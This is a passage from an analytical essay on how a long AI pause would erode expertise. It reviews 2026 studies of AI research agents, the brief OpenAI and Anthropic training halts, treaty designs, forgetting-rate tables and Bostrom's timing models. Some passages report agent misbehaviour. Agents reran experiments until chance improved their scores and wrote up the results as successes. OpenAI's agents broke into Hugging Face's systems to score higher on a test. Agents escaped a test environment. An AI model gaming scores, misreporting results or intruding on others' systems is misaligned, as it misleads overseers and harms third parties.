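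Choosing what to try next is closer to the skill veterans have. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill by having models design experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate model did all the coding. The study also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared each model with the best expert. Each model and expert had 40 hours on one chip. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same results as the experts with less than half the computing (2.3 times as efficient, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

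The experts were better at handling noise. The strongest began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The Glasgow physicists had a similar habit before Checkhov came to visit. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though four problems leave a lot of room for chance. They found no newly invented method in the 540 model submissions they classified or in any of the experts' submissions.

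Agents do best when somebody else has defined success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in a model, such as deception, that public tests can measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Starting from the researchers' ideas didn't help the agents. Agents did worse in *PostTrainBench*, where they had ten hours on one chip to post-train a small model. The best agent scored 27.9 percent, while the developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1 percent. The developers used far more time, data and computing, so lack of skill explains only part of that difference.

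Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe the test that comes closest to a restart. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and asked for a new post-training method, hoping it would match one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the paper on the human method or had internet access. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results sound like successes.

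Owen and Bye then tried models that did know the method. GPT-6 Astra had evidently memorized parts of the paper and did best, but still fell short of the published result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. In a separate trial, Fable 5 had the text of the paper and also fell short. As in Collins's laser case, the agents had the published description and plenty of equipment but couldn't match the inventors' results. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* had found much the same on a smaller scale. Its agents struggled to reproduce known improvements to a training program, even with detailed hints. Neither study shows how human newcomers would have done with the same paper, and the researchers who copied R1 did quite well.

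The agents struggle most with open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The unpublished papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

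The agents did all the engineering themselves, which most of the study's collaborators hadn't expected, but they showed poor judgment. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak experiments, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI models they asked for reviews raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. The human reviewers may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had themselves answered the same questions in their own way, but they were probably not harsh enough to give a good paper a score of 1.

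The agents seem to have lacked something much like Collins's collective tacit knowledge, since what counts as a good enough answer to a research question depends on what researchers in the field currently accept. *IdeaTaste* (2026) supports this with a much larger sample, comparing more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers later published in the same areas. The agents often picked the same problems as the researchers and gave similar reasons for working on them, but they arrived at the same concrete approaches much less often.

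The difficulty of a restart therefore depends heavily on its goal. A team that wanted an equivalent of its old model would have a clear target, because it could run the stored model and compare scores at every stage. Agents already do well on many problems of this type. To resume progress, the team would also have to decide what was worth trying, and agents are still poor at that. In August 2026, Prime Intellect had agents without internet access speed up the training of a small model. The best ones made large gains, but every change that worked resembled something already in the literature.

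These results go out of date quickly. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the models stored during a pause that began a year later would probably be much better assistants. But even the newest models fall short at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

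A stored assistant also has weaknesses that a retired engineer doesn't. It needs working chips, and a pause that banned the use of existing models would make it unavailable. It can describe a company's unpublished methods only if the company trained it on them or kept the documents for it to read. It may also refuse to help, as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both did on one of TasteVal's eight problems.

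### Reproduction in a busy field

Every reproduction described here took place while AI research was booming. The people who copied R1 had been training models the month before. They used software that other people maintained, rented chips from companies that kept them running, and could ask strangers online when something broke. ByteDance's missing details took only two months to find, partly because many other groups were looking for them too.

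People also kept moving between laboratories. Moonshot's founder had worked at Google and Meta. xAI got close to the frontier within two years of its founding in 2023, but its founding team came largely from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. Meta caught up by hiring from its rivals. In each case, these people may have brought some of the knowledge with them, and outsiders cannot tell how much.

None of this tests a restart after the teams have dispersed. Owen and Bye's agents, isolated with a paper and a supply of chips, came closest, but they fell short. They were AI models of 2026 working alone, whereas a real restart would probably pair such models, or better ones, with human newcomers. An experiment could come closer by recruiting capable engineers who had never trained a large model and giving them a complete archive such as OLMo's and a stored AI assistant, but no contact with anyone who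 had trained one. Livermore did something similar with three young physicists in the 1960s, and an AI version would have the advantage that participants could build and test their model.

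## What a long AI pause would erode: arguments and projections

In 2026, two leading AI companies each halted part of their training for a few weeks. These halts give a first look at how a company stops and resumes training, but they were far too short to show how several idle years would affect its skills.

### The short halts of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In an August 18 post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned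 to release, and had used the time to strengthen the security and monitoring of its research systems. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller ones continued.

Some of the work took longer than two weeks to resume. OpenAI had also cut off research jobs in which its strongest models could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed them one by one to decide which could safely restart. In mid-August a significant number were still waiting to move to more isolated systems. OpenAI had raised its security standards and the old setups no longer met them, which explains the delay far better than forgetting could after only a few weeks. The Fogbank plant opened late partly for a similar reason. After a long pause meant to make AI safer, a restarted program would probably have to satisfy rules that didn't exist when it stopped, which would take time even if everyone remembered everything.

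In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that no incident had prompted the delay. He said the company wanted better security for its weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

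Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from an AI progress model built by Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Amodei and Lifland could both be right. Anthropic may lose much of its lead over its rivals in six weeks while the field slows very little, because the company's smaller experiments continue and produce much of the progress.

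One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one model and was moving on to its next stage, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that was the case. But a halt that could be mistaken for an ordinary gap between training runs is probably too short for anyone to lose much skill.

Even a complete stop of that length would have done little damage. At the rate of forgetting that Benkard estimated for Lockheed, a program would lose about 2 percent of its experience in two idle weeks and about 5.5 percent in six. Both companies also kept staff working with the same code and machines, and everyone expected to resume. In that respect the halts resemble the strikes at aircraft plants, after which the same workers returned to the same jobs.

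We may learn more in the long run from Anthropic's staff transfers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment and security "for the indefinite future", and was now moving more than 100 others. If they stay away for years, their old teams will have to manage without them, though they will still be at the same company, where former colleagues can ask them questions.

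### Three ways to pause

A long pause could stop only the largest training runs, or nearly everything involved in making better models. If it stopped only the largest runs, researchers could still use small models to look for better methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think this would not be enough, because better methods would keep making models of the permitted size more capable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, likely to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty also restricts research that leads toward superintelligence, and they expect the halt to last for decades if necessary.

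The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could do smaller ones. By Epoch AI's estimate, training GPT-5 took about 66 times the upper limit, and even Ai2's much smaller OLMo 3 slightly exceeded it. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current AI, and would track new AI chips instead of banning them.

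A harsher pause would also stop AI chip production and make developers destroy their model weights. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book inspired the draft treaty, propose a partly similar ban. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarizes their book as calling for a global ban that covers advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

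The table projects what would happen under each pause design if the whole world complied. The entries are informed guesses based on how other halted programs decayed.

| What stops | Part | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | People | Nearly all still in the field | Few have managed a very large run recently | Most who ever managed one have moved on |
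| | Records | In daily use | Current, except code for large runs | Code for large runs needs rewriting |
| | Models | In use | Small models have improved a lot | The models of 2026 are museum pieces |
| | Hardware | More and better chips | Much more computing power | Far more than before the pause |
| Capability research too | People | In other jobs, easy to recall | Teams gone, no new trainees | Youngest veterans are about 40 |
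| | Records | Complete if companies saved them | Old software is hard to run | Readable, but few people can judge them |
| | Models | In use | In use, with dated knowledge | In use if someone maintains them |
| | Hardware | More chips, under inspection | Chips designed mainly for running models | Plentiful, but unfamiliar to veterans |
| AI chip production too, and weights destroyed | People | In other jobs, easy to recall | AI chip designers have moved to other chips | Hardly anyone in practice |
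| | Records | Published papers survive | Published papers survive | Published papers survive |
| | Models | Hidden copies of open-weight models | Hidden copies | Hidden copies, with little to run them on |
| | Hardware | Existing chips still work | Many have failed | Few left, but ordinary chip plants still run |

A pause that covered only large training runs would erode a fairly narrow skill, the judgment needed to manage them, which small runs teach only in part. After a fifteen-year pause, a new team would probably ruin several large runs before getting one right, but each failure would cost much less than in 2026 because computing would be cheaper. The team could easily match a pre-pause model, and with fifteen years of improvements in methods and chips, it might soon far surpass it.

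Stopping research as well would break up the teams, but if the halt were worldwide, returning researchers would find the field much as they left it, apart from the chips. By contrast, an AI researcher who left in 2016 and came back in 2026 would have found most of their knowledge out of date, because everyone else had kept working. A company's expertise would also go out of date faster if it stopped while its rivals continued.

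The order to destroy weights would mainly remove closed models, because nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The best open-weight models trail the closed ones by less than a year, so a restarted program that found a hidden copy of one would lose little progress in model quality. It would lose much more if the companies also destroyed their unpublished records.

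A ban on AI chips wouldn't destroy the skill of making advanced chips either, because the same factories can make processors for phones and ordinary computers. That work would keep the engineers in practice, much as nuclear power stations would preserve some weapons skills in a disarmed country. The world would lose the engineers' skill only if it gave up all advanced chip making, which would be a far greater loss than giving up AI chips. The designers of AI chips and of the networks that connect them would disperse sooner than the manufacturing engineers.

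### Two assumed rates of forgetting

The retention factor from the factory studies gives a rough sense of how large the loss could be. Nobody has measured it for AI, so the table uses two assumed values, Lockheed's 0.96 a month and a higher 0.99. It also shows the result if the program keeps doing a tenth of its earlier work during the halt, assuming it had worked at a steady rate before.

| Share of experience left | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 15 years |
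|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.96, all work stops | 61% | 8.6% | 0.06% |
| δ = 0.99, all work stops | 89% | 55% | 16% |
| δ = 0.96, a tenth of the work continues | 65% | 18% | 10% |
| δ = 0.99, a tenth of the work continues | 90% | 59% | 25% |

A program that stopped completely would lose half its experience in about 17 months at the lower retention rate, and in a little under six years at the higher one. The choice of rate hardly matters for a one-year pause, since most of the experience survives either way. It matters most for a pause of about five years, which might leave a program with just over half its experience at the higher rate and very little at the lower one.

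Frontier AI could plausibly have a low retention factor, because its teams are young, change jobs often, and rely on mostly unwritten judgment. But much of their knowledge is in code, which remains when people leave, and AI assistants can help newcomers use it. Nobody knows whether this would outweigh the knowledge lost through turnover.

Both values probably exaggerate the loss over fifteen years. A halted AI program might lose a lot in its first two years, when the teams dissolve, and much less after that, as happened with the aircraft programs that restarted. The table also measures only experience. A company that had lost all its experience could still run its old models, so the loss would appear only when it tried to make a better one.

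### Whether a pause could become permanent

Bostrom, a philosopher known for his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, worries that governments could introduce a pause as a brief measure and then make it permanent or keep extending it. He compares repeated extensions to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The decision might also rest with people who are neither old nor sick and so can wait a few decades. By then, a new group with the same reason to wait may have replaced them.

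Bostrom is fairly relaxed about a leading developer that slows down on its own, because competition normally ends such a pause when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should. A strictly enforced global ban has the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

Permanence matters a great deal to Bostrom because of what superintelligence might do for people now alive. Suppose that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would cure aging and raise this to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of its killing everyone, x, satisfies

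(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which allows a risk of up to about 97 percent. The result depends on counting only people who already exist. Anyone who also cares about future generations has much more to lose from extinction and good reason to wait longer.

Lost expertise would make Bostrom's worry about a pause worse, though it isn't on his list of ways a pause could go wrong. Each idle year would raise the cost of restarting and reduce the number of people whose careers depend on a restart. In 1992 the F-1 engine had a good archive and hundreds of veterans, yet no one sponsored its revival. The comparison is weaker for a pause that lets people use existing models, because the AI companies, their customers and the chip makers would still be in business and would have good reason to lobby for a restart.

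Losing skills would also extend the delay past the official end of the pause. Bostrom's basic model assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year without superintelligence, and that developers could launch it at any time. If a program needed three years after the pause to relearn its craft, about 7 percent of the people alive when the pause ended would die in that time at that rate. For someone who shares Bostrom's assumptions, this is a reason to preserve the skills during any long pause.

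The pause Bostrom prefers would erode very little tacit knowledge. He recommends moving quickly until a superintelligent system is ready and then waiting, usually for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. Researchers would study and test that system during the wait, so the teams would stay together and might learn faster than before.

### Whether a restart would be too fast

Bostrom also lists the opposite danger, that chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause and leave developers with a great deal of unused capacity when it ends. AI could then advance explosively, and people would have had no chance to get used to the weaker systems that would otherwise have come first. In the extreme case, the pause would hold until someone could run a dangerous model on consumer hardware, and after that no government could control it.

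Recent modeling of much smaller restrictions gives this argument some support. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own research, and Anthropic has promised to try 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates are of similar size, with a wait of 60 to 90 days delaying the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Lifland used the same group's model, so the agreement isn't independent evidence, but the reasoning is sensible, and a pause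 that lets researchers keep making progress will leave less to restart.

Lost skill would slow the rebound after a pause. A novice team would waste a lot of its computing power at first, but it would have so much that it could make up for some of its poor judgment by running more trials.

Restarting with more computing power but less experience might be more dangerous than either a smooth restart or a failed one. After a fifteen-year pause, people who had never trained a frontier model could have far more computing power than anyone had in 2026. Few of them would remember how agents had escaped from a test environment, or which early signs of trouble turned out to matter. This extends Bostrom's overhang argument, which covers hardware and algorithms, to include inexperience. It suggests that a restart should begin with small models even if the hardware allows large ones.

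### Forgetting as part of the purpose

Supporters of a long pause may see some loss of skill as useful. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. A country might be tempted to cheat during such a long pause, so governments would care about breakout time, which is how long a cheater would need to go from compliance to a dangerous model. If the cheater had to rebuild its teams first, inspectors would have longer to notice.

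Scher and colleagues justify their research limits as a way to stop algorithms from improving. The limits would also erode expertise, because people barred from practicing a skill eventually lose it and students won't train for careers that the law forbids. This loss is an inference from how the limits would work, and it would happen whether or not anyone intended it. It would resemble the decay that Ritchie describes in a disarming country's weapons complex.

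Yudkowsky and Soares propose a pause treaty with no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Doing so would require people who know how to build it. The loss of expertise that makes it harder to cheat on the treaty would also leave a legitimate project with inexperienced staff, unless it could recover the skills in some other way.

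Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Whether other countries keep developing AI also affects how much expertise a pause would erode. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. In either case the skill would survive somewhere. A country that wanted to resume might hire foreign experts, as the Barrow shipyard did, but the experts' governments might not let them go. Only a worldwide pause could make the skill disappear, and Bostrom thinks that kind of pause is the most likely to become permanent.

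### What a pause could preserve

An archive is the cheapest measure. RAND advises those closing a factory to assume that none of the present workers will return, and that advice would apply here. Before its teams dispersed, each company could save its code, supporting software, data, training logs and weights. The records of failed experiments, which companies seldom publish, might be the most useful part, though they would be equally useful to a thief. One safeguard would be to encrypt the archive and divide the key between the United States and China, so that neither could open it alone. Each would still have to trust the other not to have kept a private copy.

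Companies could also keep their experts near the work by giving them safety research. OpenAI gave safety work similar priority in August, when it moved safety and alignment jobs to its new secure systems before other work. Safety researchers train models, design rewards and study what goes wrong in a run, and capability researchers do much the same with a different goal. Anthropic evidently thinks its engineers can switch, since it is moving more than 100 of them at once. A government that broke the pause could move them back just as quickly. A large safety program would therefore preserve the skills for a lawful restart but also shorten a cheater's breakout time.

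Small-scale training would preserve some of the practical skill. The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 percent of their rated speed, they could complete a training run of 10^22 operations, the most the treaty allows without approval, in about 18 days. A run of that size is enough to train a model of 1.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, so a university course could still teach students to build a small model from scratch. The same chips would need about five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 operations.

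The retention table suggests that continuing some of the work might help a lot over a long pause. If a tenth of it continued, a program with a retention factor of 0.96 would have 10 percent of its experience left after fifteen years, compared with almost none if all work stopped. But small runs wouldn't count in full, because they don't teach anyone how to manage thousands of chips. Lockheed lost some of its experience when it switched to a shorter version of the same airliner, which is a much smaller change than going from 16 chips to 16,000.

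People who practice on small models will also discover better ways to train them. Those discoveries would make permitted models more capable and reduce the amount of computing that anyone violating the pause would need to hide. A rule could allow students to repeat known methods but not to test new ones. It would be hard to enforce, because a student who changes one setting to see what happens is doing research.

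A government could instead pay a small reserve team to train one large model every few years under inspection and then delete it. These exercises would preserve skills that people can't learn from small training runs, but each would produce a new frontier model that somebody might steal. American weapons designers kept their sense of purpose after nuclear testing ended partly because the country still had warheads to maintain. A reserve team that deleted everything it made would have no such ongoing work, and might struggle to recruit good people.

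Enforcing the treaty would itself preserve some expertise. Scher and colleagues propose checking compliance through inspections of chips, interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers. Inspectors would have to know enough about training to distinguish it from ordinary use of a model. Interviewers would need a list of the people who could run a secret project, and that list would also help anyone who wanted to restart development recruit them.

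### Whether safety expertise would survive

Most arguments for a pause assume that safety research will get ahead while capability research stops. Safety researchers could keep working, but their skill might erode in a different way. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, when researchers can examine it and use its help. Before that, they have to work with weaker models and guess which findings will carry over. He also expects progress on any one system to slow after the first year or so, as researchers solve the easier problems.

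A pause that began in 2026 would leave safety researchers with the models of 2026. They would probably learn a lot in the first few years, because developers have so far replaced their models faster than anyone could study them. After ten years, a researcher might know one old model extremely well and have no idea whether its successors would behave the same way. Researchers who couldn't test their methods on a more capable model could become overconfident, as American weapons designers did during the testing halt of 1958 to 1961.

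In Bostrom's simplest model, the speed of safety progress largely determines whether waiting is worthwhile. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the chance of catastrophe if developers launch superintelligence now, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates without and with superintelligence, 0.025 and about 0.0007. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe starts at 50 percent. If safety work cuts it by a fifth every year, the best delay is about 7.3 years, by which time the chance has fallen to about 10 percent. If safety work cuts it by only 2 percent a year, the expression in square brackets drops below 1 and the formula recommends no delay at all.

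The second result will seem perverse to anyone who thinks a 50 percent chance of killing everyone is unacceptable, and it again comes from counting only people now alive. Supporters of a pause can still learn from it without accepting that premise. If safety skills decayed along with other skills, a long pause would do nearly as much harm and achieve much less, so a government that wanted one would have to spend heavily on safety research from the start.

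The effect on safety research also depends on the type of pause. If only large runs stopped, safety researchers could test their ideas on a steady supply of new small models. A ban on capability research would need an exemption for safety research, and officials would have to decide case by case whether a better way to train models to be honest would also improve model training in general. If developers had destroyed their weights and the chips were failing, safety researchers would have mostly theory left to work on. They could still make progress on paper, as the physicists in Livermore's bomb experiment did, but they couldn't test whether their methods worked.
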